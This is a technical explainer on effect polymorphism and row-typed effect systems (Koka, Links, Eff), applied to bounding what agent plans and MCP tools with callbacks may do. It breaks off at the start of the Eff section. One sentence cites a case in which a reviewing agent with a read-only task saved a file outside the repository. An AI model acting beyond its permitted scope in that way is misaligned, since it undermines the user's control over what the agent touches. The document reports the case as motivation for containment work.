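# Effect polymorphism and effect rows for agent tools that take callbacks

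## Effects, tools and callbacks

An ordinary function type in a programming language describes the values that go into a function and the value that comes out. An effect system extends the type to list what the function may do along the way, such as reading a file, throwing an error or sending mail. Effect polymorphism handles functions that take other functions as arguments, so that their effects depend on what the caller passes in. Language researchers worked out these ideas in the 1980s with parallel computers in mind. They now have a second use in programs that language models write or run, where someone often has to decide what a program may do to the outside world before anybody has read it.

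### Agents, tools and plans

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which the program that hosts the model, called the client, calls tools offered by a server. MCP's main software libraries were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

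The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines a tool as having a name, a prose description and an input schema. A tool may also have an output schema and annotations about its behaviour. The schemas serve as types. For example, a weather tool takes a place name as text and returns the weather as text.

A plan is a program that combines tool calls with ordinary control flow, such as loops and conditions. Either a person or the model may write it. An agent has a plan in this sense if it writes twenty lines of code to go through a folder and mail out a summary, but not if it calls one tool, looks at the result and then picks the next tool.

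### What an ordinary type leaves out

A function of type `string -> string` might reverse its input, read the file named by the input and return its contents, or mail the input to a stranger and return "ok". The type doesn't show which. Leijen (2014) makes the same point about functions from integers to integers in *Koka*, a paper on a research language of that name. Their type doesn't show whether they access the file system, throw an exception or never return.

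MCP partly fills this gap with annotations, four yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A tool without annotations counts as the worst case on all four. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, and clients must distrust annotations from any server they do not trust. The danger of a tool such as `search_emails`, according to the same post, depends on which other tools the agent has.

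Annotations also apply only to individual tools. The protocol has no rule for computing an annotation for a plan that calls a read-only tool and then a destructive one. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new language for agent systems, identifies the same gap in current agent frameworks, where callbacks and changeable lists of tools hide behaviour that parameter and return types do not describe. One of its cases is a reviewing agent that had a read-only task but saved an unrelated image outside the repository.

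### Effects and labels

An effect is anything a function does besides returning a value, and an effect label is a name in a type for one kind of effect. Consider an office agent with five tools:

| Tool | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `string -> <fs_read> string` | returns the contents of a file |
| `write_file` | `(string, string) -> <fs_write> ()` | writes text to a file |
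| `web_get` | `string -> <net> string` | fetches a web page |
| `send_mail` | `(string, string) -> <mail> ()` | mails a text to an address |
| `ask_person` | `string -> <approve> bool` | puts a yes-or-no question to a person |

The angle brackets hold the effect row, the collection of labels on a function type. An empty row, `<>`, marks a pure function, one that only computes. The empty parentheses stand for a result that contains no information.

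The row sits on the function arrow because it describes what happens when the program calls the function. Park (2026), in *Lecture 26*, a university lecture on effect systems, calls the effect on the arrow latent, since defining the function does not cause it. A plan can define a function that mails the director, store it in a variable and pass it around, and no mail goes out until something calls it.

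Park's rules for working out the effect of a whole program are short. The statement

`Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε`

means that the expression *e* has type τ and effect ε, given the assumptions Γ about its variables. If the body of a function has effect ε, the function itself is a value with no effect, and ε goes onto its arrow. A call has three contributions: the effect ε₁ of computing the function, the effect ε₂ of computing the argument, and the latent effect ε on the arrow, which together give ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε. A conditional takes the union of the effects of its test and both its branches, because the checker does not know which branch will run.

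Here is a small plan to try them on:

```
fun send_report(path, address)
  val text = read_file(path)
  if ask_person("Send this report?") then
    send_mail(address, text)
```

The call to `read_file` adds `fs_read`, the test adds `approve`, and the branch adds `mail`. The missing `else` branch adds no effects. The arrow in `send_report`'s type therefore carries `<fs_read, approve, mail>`. The labels `fs_write` and `net` are absent, so the plan will not write a file or fetch a web page, whatever the report contains.

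In Park's system, only a handler can remove a label. A handler is code that intercepts an operation and decides what it does, as a `catch` block does for exceptions. If the protected code has effect ε₁ and the `catch` block has effect ε₂, the whole has effect (ε₁ \ {exn}) ∪ ε₂, where `exn` is the label for exceptions and the backslash removes it. The same rule applies to other labels. If someone tests `send_report` under a handler that intercepts each call to `send_mail`, writes the message to a file instead and lets the plan continue, the effect is `<fs_read, approve, fs_write>`.

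Soundness makes these labels useful. An effect system is sound if no run of a program performs an effect whose label is missing from the program's type. Leijen proves that in Koka, an expression whose type lacks `exn` never throws an unhandled exception, and one whose type lacks `div`, the label for possible non-termination, always finishes.

Soundness makes the row an upper bound, so it can list effects that don't happen. For example, `send_report` carries the label `mail`, but no mail goes out if the person answers no. Effect systems also allow a program to carry more labels than it needs, under a rule called subeffecting, which lets a computation with fewer effects be used wherever more are allowed. A checker that put all five labels on every plan would be sound but uninformative. In practice, an effect system is more useful when it leaves in fewer unnecessary labels.

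The bound also depends on the tools' effect labels, which the checker assumes are correct. If the server behind `web_get` secretly mails a copy of every page to its owner, the type of every plan that uses `web_get` is wrong. An effect system for agents therefore has the same problem with untrusted servers as MCP, but it adds a way to work out a plan's effects from the labels of its tools.

### Tools that take callbacks

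That step is easy as long as a plan calls its tools by name. It gets harder once the plan passes them to something else. A callback is a function that a program passes to another function, which may call it, and a higher-order tool is a tool or plan that takes callbacks. The office agent has three:

- `for_each(items, f)` calls `f` on every item of a list and returns the list of results.
- `retry(f)` calls `f` and, if it fails, tries again a few times.
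- `fallback(f, g)` calls `f` and, if that fails, calls `g` instead.

In MCP, a tool that fails while running returns an ordinary result with an error flag. `retry` and `fallback` can check that flag, so failure needs no effect label here.

The labels that belong on the arrow of `for_each` depend on its callback, `f`. The body of `for_each` contains a loop and a call to `f`. The loop has no effect worth recording, so `for_each` has whatever effects `f` has. It reads files when the callback is `read_file` and sends mail when the callback calls `send_mail`.

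Suppose that the language nevertheless demands a fixed set of labels *L*. To be sound, `for_each` may then accept only callbacks whose effects lie within *L*, and every call to it has effect *L*, however little the callback does. The choices look like this:

| Fixed set *L* | Callbacks that `for_each` accepts | Effect of `for_each(paths, read_file)` |
|---|---|---|
| empty | pure functions | rejected |
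| `fs_read` | pure functions and `read_file` | `fs_read` |
| `fs_read`, `net` | those, and `web_get` | `fs_read`, `net` |
| all five labels | everything | all five labels |

The small sets make `for_each` nearly unusable. With the empty set it cannot call any tools, and with only `fs_read` the programmer has to write separate loops for web pages and mail. The full set accepts every callback, but it gives a plan that only reads a folder the same type as one that also posts the folder to a website and mails it to a competitor without asking for permission. A user who wants to forbid `mail` would have to refuse both plans, though the first is harmless.

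Keeping several versions of `for_each` doesn't help much either. Five labels have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so covering them all would take 32 copies with identical bodies. Ten labels would take 1,024.

Effect polymorphism replaces all the copies with one type:

`for_each : (list<a>, a -> e b) -> e list<b>`

`a` and `b` stand for any types, as in ordinary generic code. `e` is a row variable, a placeholder that the checker fills in at each call. Because `e` appears on both the callback's arrow and the arrow of `for_each`, `for_each` may have any effect the callback may have, and no others. The checker sets `e` to `<fs_read>` in `for_each(paths, read_file)` and to `<mail>` in a loop that mails a list of customers. Leijen gives the same type to `map`, the standard function for applying another function to every element of a list.

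The type of `retry` follows the same pattern, `(() -> e a) -> e a`. One limitation is that a row of this kind lists kinds of action but not how often they occur. A plan that retries `send_mail` may send the same message three times, yet it has the same type as a plan that sends it once. `fallback` is more awkward because it has two callbacks. If `f` fetches a web page and `g` reads a saved copy from disk, the type of the whole must cover both `net` and `fs_read`, and languages differ in how they express that.

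### A callback in the Model Context Protocol

MCP supports callbacks through a mechanism other than tool arguments. The arguments are JSON data, and JSON cannot represent functions.

The clearest case is sampling, which lets a tool call the client's language model while the tool is still running. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes this as model calls nested inside other server features. The server needs no account with a model provider, and the client controls which model answers. The request can also include the server's own tools. The model then chooses which tools to call, the server runs them and sends back the results, and this may repeat for several rounds.

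The callback is the function that answers the request. According to the Model Context Protocol's Python library guide *Multi-round-trip requests*, the programmer registers a `sampling_callback` with the client and then calls tools as usual. The call returns a plain result, and the caller doesn't see the rounds in between.

Such a call may have any effect of the tool or of the registered callback. If the callback shows the prompt to a person first, as the specification recommends, `approve` belongs in the call's effect row. If it forwards the prompt to a model on a remote machine, `net` belongs there too. The tool's schema is the same in either case, so it doesn't show which effects the callback adds.

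The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated sampling, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it. The recommended replacement is for the server to call a model provider directly. That would turn a variable effect into a fixed one, because the tool would always use the network and the client could no longer influence the model call.

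The same revision changed how callbacks work. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that the server previously sent its own request to the client and kept the original call open until the answer came. Now the server ends the call with a list of what it still needs, and the client obtains the answers and repeats the call with them attached. The Python library does this automatically, for at most ten rounds unless the programmer sets another limit. Little has changed for an effect system, because the same registered callbacks run during what looks to the caller like a single call. Elicitation, the protocol's version of passing `ask_person` to a tool, lets a tool have the client ask the user a question. This kind of callback is not on the list of deprecated features.

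### Where effect polymorphism came from

The idea comes from John Lucassen and David Gifford at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lucassen (1987) developed it in *Types and Effects*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Gifford. To improve a program, for instance by running parts of it at the same time, a compiler has to know their side effects. The existing methods for finding these needed a call graph, a map of which procedure calls which. Once programs can pass procedures as arguments and store them in data structures, nobody can in general compute that map exactly in advance. Lucassen therefore put the effect into the procedure's type, so that it stays with the procedure wherever it is passed or stored, and let procedures be polymorphic in effects as they already were in types. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) presented the work at a leading conference on programming languages. Their paper,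 *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, uses effects to find which expressions a parallel computer must run in a particular order. Effect systems were slow to reach everyday programming. A later paper, *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, counts only one in a widespread industrial language, Java's checked exceptions, and attributes this mainly to how much programmers have to write for effect-polymorphic functions. Lucassen's compiler could infer most of the effects, but the programmer still had to write them out at certain points.

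## Row variables and how Koka infers them

Koka's compiler works out types like that of `for_each` by itself, so the programmer doesn't have to write them. It uses Hindley–Milner inference, the standard way to infer types in languages such as ML and Haskell, with an extra step for comparing effect rows. Koka's counterpart of `for_each` is `map`, which has the same type, here with its variables listed after `forall`:

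`map : forall<a, b, e> (list<a>, a -> e b) -> e list<b>`

This type means that for any types `a` and `b` and any effect row `e`, `map` takes a list of `a`s and a function that turns an `a` into a `b` with effect `e`. Calling `map` has effect `e` and returns a list of `b`s.

The type of `map` has no `div` label, although `map` calls itself. Koka normally gives recursive functions this label because they might never finish, but leaves it out when a simple check shows that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of data. `map` passes this check because it always calls itself on a shorter list.

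### A function with two callbacks

With one callback, it is fairly obvious where the row variable goes. With two, there are several possibilities. Leijen compares them on this function:

```
fun foo(f, g)
  f()
  g()
  error("hi")
```

`error` throws an exception, so `foo` has the effects of `f`, the effects of `g`, and `exn`. Here are three ways to write that down:

```
Union:        (() -> e1 (), () -> e2 ()) -> (e1 ∪ e2 ∪ exn) ()

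Constraints:  (() -> e1 (), () -> e2 ()) -> e3 ()
              where e1 ≤ e3, e2 ≤ e3 and exn ≤ e3

Shared row:   (() -> <exn | e> (), () -> <exn | e> ()) -> <exn | e> ()
```

The union is the most direct and matches Park's rules for adding up effects, but it causes trouble during unification, the step in which the checker looks for values of the variables that make two types identical. This step is needed whenever two types must match, for example when the two branches of a conditional return different functions. With unions, it can produce equations such as e1 ∪ e2 = e3 ∪ e4, which have no unique solution. Even e1 ∪ e2 = {fs_read, net} has nine solutions, because each label may belong to e1, to e2 or to both. There is no basis for choosing one of them, so the checker would have to keep the equation as part of the type.

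The constraints avoid that choice. A constraint `e1 ≤ e3` means that `e3` allows everything `e1` allows. Leijen had already tried this design with Ross Tate in a prototype language called Fox. *Convenient Explicit Effects using Type Inference with Subeffects* (Tate and Leijen, 2010) derives a type with six variables and three constraints for `apply(f, x)`, a function that only calls `f` on `x`. Their system can simplify this type to `(a -> e b, a) -> e b`, but it can't remove all the constraints for `twice(f, x)`, which computes `f(f(x))`.

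Checking types that programmers write is a bigger problem, because the compiler must decide whether the written constraints imply the inferred ones, and no algorithm can do this in general. Even with finitely many effects and constraints that contain only variables, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Tate and Leijen therefore banned subtype constraints from written types. This meant programmers could not write the most general type of `twice`, although the compiler could infer it. Tate and Leijen had not seen a program where this mattered.

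Leijen nevertheless dropped the design for Koka. In practice the constraints often became complex, and combining subtyping with polymorphism can make inference undecidable. Other researchers have kept working on constraints, and *Deciding not to Decide* (2025) presents sound and complete effect inference for a language in which functions can take polymorphic arguments.

Koka uses the shared row, so `f` and `g` must have the same row, and that row must contain `exn` even if neither callback throws anything. Callers rarely notice this restriction, because Koka can usually enlarge the rows of the functions they pass in.

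### Rows and typing rules

A row in Koka has one of three forms:

- `<>`, the empty row
- `e`, a row variable
- `<l | r>`, a label `l` in front of another row `r`

The row `<fs_read, net | e>` is short for `<fs_read | <net | e>>`. A closed row such as `<fs_read, net>` ends in the empty row, and an open row ends in a variable. A row cannot contain two variables, so Koka cannot express the combined effects of `f` and `g` as a row with a separate variable for each.

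Two rows are equal if swapping neighbouring labels that differ can turn one into the other. Thus `<fs_read, net>` equals `<net, fs_read>`, and repeated swaps can bring any label to the front. Koka takes this rule from *Extensible records with scoped labels* (Leijen, 2005), where it lets a program use a record regardless of the order of its fields. A row may also contain the same label twice, and `<exn, exn>` is different from `<exn>`, for reasons given in the next section.

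The main typing rules are below. They use Park's notation, but with `t` for the expression, because `e` stands for a row variable here.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Γ gives `x` the type σ | `Γ ⊢ x : σ ! ε` for any ε |
| Function | `Γ, x : τ₁ ⊢ t : τ₂ ! ε₂` | `Γ ⊢ fn(x) t : τ₁ -> ε₂ τ₂ ! ε` for any ε |
| Application | `Γ ⊢ t₁ : τ₂ -> ε τ ! ε` and `Γ ⊢ t₂ : τ₂ ! ε` | `Γ ⊢ t₁(t₂) : τ ! ε` |
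| Generalization | `Γ ⊢ t : τ ! <>` and the variable `a` is not free in Γ | `Γ ⊢ t : ∀a. τ ! ε` for any ε |

The variable rule allows any effect row, even though looking up a variable has no effects, because Koka has no separate rule for adding labels later. The row therefore has to be large enough from the start. The function rule likewise allows any row for the definition itself.

Koka differs from Park's system mainly in its application rule. Park's rule takes the union of a call's three effects, while Koka's uses the same ε for all three. This replaces unions with equations between rows, which unification can solve.

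Generalization turns a leftover variable into one that each use can fill in differently. Koka only generalizes expressions with no effects, because generalizing others could be unsafe with mutable data. Suppose a plan creates an empty, mutable list called `log`. If Koka generalized its type, `log` could be a list of strings in one line and a list of numbers in the next, so the plan could store a string and read it back as a number. Creating the list has a state effect, so Koka doesn't generalize its type. Defining a function has no effects, so Koka can generalize every function definition. Leijen notes that it would also be safe to generalize expressions that may throw or run forever.

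### Unifying two rows

The inference algorithm gives unknown types and effects fresh variables, then unifies whatever the rules require to be equal. To unify a row `<l | r>` with another row `s`, it does the following:

1. It looks for `l` in `s`, starting at the front. If it finds a different label, it keeps that label and moves on to the next.
2. If it finds `l`, it removes it and keeps the rest of `s`.
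3. If it reaches a row variable without finding `l`, it replaces the variable with `<l | e'>`, where `e'` is new. This adds `l` to `s`. The rest of `s` now ends in `e'`.
4. If it reaches `<>`, unification fails, because a closed row can't take another label.
5. If it succeeds, it unifies `r` with the rest of `s`.

Leijen's printed rule for skipping a label appears to contain a slip, because it puts `l` back into the remaining row in place of the label it skipped. A worked example in *Sound and Complete Type Inference for Closed Effect Rows* (Ikemori, Cong and colleagues, 2022) keeps the skipped label, as above.

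For example, take `<exn | e1>` and `<div | e2>`. These are the rows of two callbacks that a plan might pass to `foo`, one that may throw and one that may run forever. The algorithm looks for `exn` in the second row. It skips `div`, reaches `e2` and sets

`e2 := <exn | e3>`

The second row is now `<div, exn | e3>`, which is equal to `<exn, div | e3>`. Without `exn`, what remains of it is `<div | e3>`, and what remains of the first row is `e1`. The algorithm sets

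`e1 := <div | e3>`

and both rows have become `<exn, div | e3>`. Each variable has taken in the label that its row lacked, and `e3` leaves room for more.

One more check keeps the algorithm from running forever. For example, the rows `<exn | e>` and `<div | e>` end in the same variable. Adding `exn` to the second row replaces `e` with `<exn | e'>`, which also changes the first row. The algorithm must then unify `<exn | e'>` with `<div | e'>`, which is the original problem with a new variable. Koka therefore rejects the pair if step 3 has replaced the variable at the end of `r`. These two rows have no solution anyway, because the first always contains one more `exn` than the second.

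### Inferring a type for `fallback(read_file, web_get)`

The office agent's `fallback` needs a type of its own before anything can call it. Its definition might look like this, where `failed` checks a result's error flag:

```
fun fallback(f, g)
  val result = f()
  if failed(result) then g() else result
```

The checker knows nothing about `f` and `g` except how the body uses them. From `f()` it gets `f : () -> e1 a`, and from `g()` it gets `g : () -> e2 b`. The two branches of the conditional must have the same type, so `a` and `b` become one variable. The parts of the body must have the same effect, so `e1` and `e2` also become one. The result is

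`fallback : (() -> e a, () -> e a) -> e a`

`fallback` calls its callbacks without arguments, but `read_file` needs a path and `web_get` needs an address. Written out in full, a plan that reads a saved page and fetches it only if that fails wraps both tools in small functions:

```
fun get_page(path, address)
  fallback(fn() read_file(path), fn() web_get(address))
```

The inference goes as follows:

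1. The declared type of `read_file` is `string -> <fs_read> string`. For this use, Koka adds a fresh variable to the row, which gives `string -> <fs_read | e1> string`. The first wrapper has type `() -> <fs_read | e1> string`.
2. In the same way, the second wrapper has type `() -> <net | e2> string`.
3. `fallback` gets fresh variables too, so its type for this call is `(() -> e3 c, () -> e3 c) -> e3 c`.
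4. Matching the first wrapper sets `c` to `string` and `e3` to `<fs_read | e1>`.
5. Matching the second wrapper means unifying `<fs_read | e1>` with `<net | e2>`. This sets `e2` to `<fs_read | e4>` and `e1` to `<net | e4>`. Both rows become `<fs_read, net | e4>`.
6. The call has the effect on the arrow of `fallback`, which is now `<fs_read, net | e4>`.

The type of `get_page` is then `(string, string) -> <fs_read, net | e4> string`. Nothing else in the type uses `e4`, so Koka removes it and displays `<fs_read, net>`. *Row Effects*, a tutorial with a small working implementation, follows the same steps for a function that performs a `read` and then a `tell`. The rows of these two operations, `<io | μ_1>` and `<writer | μ_2>`, merge into `<io, writer | β>`, and the last step replaces `β` with the empty row.

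During the call, the wrapper around `read_file` has `net` in its row, though it never uses the network. This is harmless here because the row of the whole call must include `net` anyway. It can matter in other plans, where sharing a row variable loses information about which callback has which effects.

### Closing rows and opening them again

Step 1 relied on Koka adding a variable to the row of `read_file`. Without such variables, the application rule would reject ordinary code such as `trim(read_file(path))`, where `trim` removes spaces from the ends of a string and has type `string -> <> string`. Computing the argument has the effect `fs_read`, but the arrow of `trim` has the empty row. The rule requires the two rows to be equal, so the call would not type-check.

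The call works if `trim` has the type `string -> e string`. The row variable `e` can become `<fs_read>` in this call, `<net>` in another and `<>` in a third. This loses no precision elsewhere, because each use of a named function gets its own fresh variable. Plain Hindley–Milner inference already gives named functions such types.

These types are awkward to read, however. Most people would describe `trim` as a function with no effects, but the row variable makes its type look more complicated. Leijen at first had Koka hide such variables only when it displayed a type. This was not enough, because programmers then often wrote the shorter, closed types in their own annotations.

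Koka now closes the types themselves. When a definition names a function, the compiler removes the variable at the end of the function's row if that variable occurs nowhere else in the type. Each time the program uses the name, the compiler adds a fresh variable. `trim` therefore has the type `string -> <> string` once defined and `string -> e string` at each use. `for_each` keeps its variable because `e` also occurs on the callback's arrow and links the callback's effects to those of `for_each`.

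Opening a row is safe for the same reason as subeffecting, and it serves the same purpose without constraints. In *Type Directed Compilation of Row-typed Algebraic Effects*, Leijen (2016) gives explicit rules for opening and closing rows and argues that together they leave the set of accepted programs unchanged. Closing makes a type less general, but opening can always restore the general type at the next use. Leijen reports that this approach worked very well in Koka programs of up to 14,000 lines.

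Closed rows also make programs faster, according to Ikemori and colleagues. A running Koka program passes along a list of the current handlers. The compiler knows each handler's position in that list if a function's row is closed, but if the row is open, the program may have to search for the right handler at run time.

### Why Koka can't do this for parameters

A function's own parameters get no such treatment. Ikemori and colleagues show what would go wrong with a small example, which looks like this with one of the office agent's tools:

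```
fun start(g)
  g()

start(fn() send_mail(address, text))
```

The correct type is `start : (() -> e a) -> e a`. If Koka also closed the type of the parameter `g` while checking the body, it would treat `g` as a function of type `() -> <> a`, infer that `g()` has no effects, and give `start` the type `(() -> e a) -> <> a`. This type accepts a callback with any effects but has an empty row itself, so the last line would send mail even though its inferred row would be `<>`.

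The row variables of `trim` and `g` look alike but have different meanings. The checker found no effects in the body of `trim`, so any row is acceptable, including the empty one. `g` is a callback whose body the checker has not analyzed, and its variable stands for one particular row that the caller will choose. Removing that variable would discard the only record of the callback's effects.

This restriction sometimes makes Koka reject harmless programs. Suppose that `preview` shows a draft to a person for approval, and that its author has annotated it to accept only pure callbacks:

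```
preview : (() -> <> string) -> <approve> bool

fun finish(f)
  preview(f)
  f()
```

The call to `preview` fixes the row of `f` as `<>`. The two lines of `finish` must have the same effect, and the first has `approve` in its row. To make them match, Koka would need to open the row of `f`, but it can't because `f` is a parameter. Koka therefore rejects `finish`, although calling a pure function after `preview` is safe.

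Koka accepts the program if the last line gives `f` a new name and calls that instead, as in `val h = f` followed by `h()`. `h` is a named function with a closed row, so Koka can open that row. Ikemori and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable and leave a better rule to future work. It seems to be rare, since they found only two places that needed the extra name in about 15,000 lines of Koka's standard libraries.

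### Proofs about inference and effects

The proofs about Koka cover two separate matters: whether the algorithm finds the right types, and whether those types are true of running programs.

For the first, Leijen proves that the algorithm is sound and complete with respect to the typing rules. Soundness means that the rules allow every type the algorithm infers. Completeness means that if the rules allow any type for an expression, the algorithm finds one, and every other valid type is an instance of it. This most general type is called the principal type. Before closing, `get_page` has the principal type `(string, string) -> <fs_read, net | e> string`, and replacing `e` with `<mail>` gives one instance.

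The proofs are mostly standard, because the algorithm is Hindley–Milner inference with extra unifications for effects. Ikemori and colleagues extended the proofs to a version with handlers, opening and closing, showing that it too infers most general types. In these core languages, a plan needs no effect annotations as long as its tools have labels.

Leijen proves that if an expression has type τ and effect ε, each step of its evaluation produces an expression with the same type and effect. It follows that an expression without `exn` in its row cannot end in an uncaught exception. If it did, the final expression would be a `throw`, whose row must contain `exn`, but evaluation does not change the row. An expression without `exn` may still throw an exception internally if it also catches it.

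The same argument does not work for `div` because a program that runs forever has no final expression to examine. Leijen uses logical relations, which define a set of well-behaved expressions for each type. An expression of an ordinary type belongs to the set if it finishes. A function must also give a well-behaved result for every well-behaved argument. Leijen then shows that every well-typed expression without `div` belongs to the set for its type.

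Mutable memory complicates this proof, because a program can loop without any function calling itself by name. For example, a memory cell can hold a function that reads the same cell and calls whatever it finds there. The core language therefore puts `div` on every read from mutable memory. Koka is less strict and adds `div` only when the program might read a function that uses the same memory. The proof also requires that exceptions carry only simple values, since a program could otherwise build a loop by passing a function out through an exception.

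The core language gives every recursive function the label `div`, but the compiler omits the label if its termination check succeeds, as it does for `map`. The theorem doesn't cover that check. Leijen also notes in a 2013 technical report that an earlier version contained a wrong lemma, which led to mistakes in several proofs.

These theorems concern effects built into the language, such as exceptions and memory. Tool labels such as `mail` need a more general result, which Leijen proved in 2016 for operations that programmers define themselves. He showed that if an expression is about to perform an operation and no handler inside that expression intercepts it, the operation's label must be in the expression's row. In the proof, function calls and definitions pass the label outwards to the surrounding expression, and only a handler for that label can remove it. So if a language declares `send_mail`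 as an operation with the label `mail`, a plan without `mail` in its row can never reach a `send_mail` that it does not handle itself.

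## Duplicate labels, presence flags and constraints in Koka, Links and Eff

Functions that contain handlers are harder to type than `for_each`, because a handler removes a label that the function's callback introduces. A good test case is `catch_errors(action, on_error)`, a higher-order tool that calls `action` and passes any exception it throws to `on_error`. `catch_errors` handles exceptions that a plan's own code throws, whereas `fallback` checks the error flag on a tool's result.

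Two functions will serve as examples:

- `load`, of type `string -> <exn, fs_read> string`, reads a file and throws an exception if the file is damaged.
- `download`, of type `string -> <exn, net> string`, does the same with a web page.

A plan might combine them with `catch_errors` in two ways:

```
catch_errors(fn() load(path), fn(err) web_get(address))
catch_errors(fn() load(path), fn(err) download(address))
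```

The call with `web_get` never throws, because `catch_errors` catches any exception from `load`. The call with `download` may throw, because nothing catches an exception from `on_error`. The rows should therefore be `<fs_read, net>` and `<exn, fs_read, net>`. The research languages Koka, Links and Eff all get this right, but with different kinds of types.

### Koka: the same label twice

Leijen gives Koka's version of `catch_errors` this type:

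`catch_errors : (() -> <exn | e> a, exception -> e a) -> e a`

The row of `action` is `exn` plus some other effects `e`, and the row of the whole call is just `e`. `on_error` also has the row `e`, so if it can throw, `e` must itself contain `exn`. In the call with `download`, unification sets `e` to `<exn, fs_read, net | e1>`, and the row of `action` becomes

`<exn, exn, fs_read, net | e1>`

One `exn` stands for the exceptions that `catch_errors` handles, and the other remains in the row of the call. The declared type of `load` has only one `exn`, but Koka opens its row at each use, so the row can include a second `exn`.

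Duplicates also keep inference simple. Suppose that a plan receives `action` as a parameter, with the annotation `() -> <exn> string`, and passes it to `catch_errors`. The checker must then solve

`<exn | e> = <exn>`

In Koka, `<exn, exn>` is not equal to `<exn>`, so the equation `<exn | e> = <exn>` has only one solution, `e = <>`. If rows were sets, `e = <exn>` would also be a solution, because adding `exn` to a row that already has it would change nothing. The two solutions would give the call different types, one that rules out exceptions and one that allows them, and neither is an instance of the other. The checker would have to pick one arbitrarily or keep the equation as an unsolved constraint.

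The number of copies of a label in a row is the number of handlers the computation needs around it, not the number of actions it performs. This matters once a program can make an operation skip a handler. Leijen describes a function, `inject`, that does this for exceptions. It adds a second `exn` to a computation's row, and the nearest `catch` then lets the exception through to the next enclosing `catch`. A programmer can use it to catch exceptions from their own code but not from a library.

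Lindley's lecture slides *Effect typing* (2022) give an example of why this is useful. A function supplies numbers from a list to a callback and signals a failure when the list runs out. A handler around it turns that failure into an empty result. But the handler also catches failures that the callback itself raises, so the caller can't tell the two apart. Lindley calls this effect pollution. In Koka, the function can make the callback's failures skip the handler.

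Skipping handlers would be dangerous with rows that drop duplicates. For example, a test handler for `send_mail` might write each message to a file. If a plan makes one call to `send_mail` skip that handler, the call sends a real message. Koka gives the plan the row `<mail, mail>`, and the handler removes one `mail`, so the remaining one shows that the plan can still send mail. With sets, the handler would remove the only `mail`, and the type would wrongly rule out any mail. *Abstracting Effect Systems for Algebraic Effect Handlers* (Yoshioka, Sekiyama and Igarashi, 2024) compares the designs in a common framework. With ordinary handlers, sets, Links-style rows and Koka-style rows are all safe. Once operations can skip handlers, sets and Links-style rows become unsound, but Koka-style rows and multisets, which record how often each element occurs, stay sound.

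Koka's inference needs only the algorithm from the previous section, and its type for `catch_errors` is the shortest of the three. But as with `fallback`, the shared row doesn't record which effects belong to which callback.

### Links: present, absent or undetermined

Links is a language for web applications in which one program covers the browser, the server and the database. Its rows can't contain a label twice. Instead, each label in a row has a flag, as Hillerström and Lindley, in *Liberating Effects with Rows and Handlers*, explain. With the types of the operations left out, the flags look like this:

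| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `{exn \| e}` | `exn` is present, so the function may throw |
| `{exn- \| e}` | `exn` is absent, so the function can't throw |
| `{exn{p} \| e}` | undetermined: `p` can become either present or absent |

In this notation, Lindley's type for the exception handler becomes

`catch_errors : (() -> {exn | e} a, exception -> {exn{p} | e} a) -> {exn{p} | e} a`

Here `e` covers all effects except exceptions, and `p` links the exceptions of `on_error` to those of the whole call. `p` becomes present with `download`, but with `web_get` it stays undetermined until the surrounding code fixes its value. `action` needs only one `exn` in either case.

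With presence flags, `e` must never contain `exn`, or the row would have two flags for the same label. Links therefore gives each row variable a kind, a sort of type for types, that lists the labels the variable may not contain. The equation `{exn | e} = {exn}` then has the single solution `e = {}`, because the kind of `e` rules out `e = {exn}`. Leijen considered this design for Koka but thought that tracking forbidden labels for every variable complicated the type system quite a bit. An older method has forbidden labels but no flags. It fails on `catch_errors` because `on_error` would have the row `e`, which can't contain `exn`, so `on_error` could never throw.

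Hillerström and Lindley show how inference settles a flag in a program that plays Nim, a game in which players take sticks from a heap. One handler, `report`, deals with the operation `Cheat`, and another, `pp`, deals with `Move`. To run `report` inside `pp`, the checker must match what `report` leaves over with what `pp` accepts:

`{Cheat{p} | e1} = {Move | e2}`

Links adds the missing label to each side, as Koka would, and both rows become `{Move, Cheat{p} | e3}`. After `pp` handles `Move`, the row is `{Move-, Cheat{p} | e3}`. The function that starts the game accepts only computations with no effects left, so `p` becomes absent and `e3` becomes empty.

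Handler types are longer in Links than in Koka. A handler's input and output rows can share a variable only for the labels that the handler leaves alone, so the output row must list every label it handles, each with a flag. Koka's output row omits those labels. Links also ties a label's presence to the type of its operation, which makes some types stricter than necessary. For example, a handler that may itself perform `Cheat` must list `Cheat` as present in its input, even if the computation it handles never performs it. An earlier version of Links kept presence and type separate, but its developers dropped this because it seemed counterintuitive for records. Hillerström and Lindley concede that it might suit effects better.

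Presence flags were useful in Links even before it had handlers, because of its database queries. The compiler turns each query into a single SQL statement and guarantees in advance that it can. It couldn't do this if the query printed something or drew a random number. Links puts all its built-in effects, including input and output, randomness and possible non-termination, under one label, `wild`. This label must be absent from the effects of a query and of any function the query calls, including callbacks.

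A label this broad would be of little use to the office agent. If `read_file` and `send_mail` were built-in functions, both would have the label `wild`, and no handler could intercept either. The agent's tools would get separate labels only if the programmer defined them as operations, like `Move` and `Cheat`.

Koka and Links still differ in how they treat labels. *A monadic interpreter and type-and-effect checker* (Raviola, Giannini and Dagnino, 2026) describes Koka as a language with scoped labels, which can repeat, and Links as one that makes a label's absence explicit. According to its release notes, Links has a new handler syntax and an optional check that tracks whether code may run more than once. The check fixes a long-standing soundness bug involving exceptions, communication channels and handlers that resume the same computation several times. Without it, a program could use a channel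 twice although its type allowed only one use.

### Eff: constraints instead of equations

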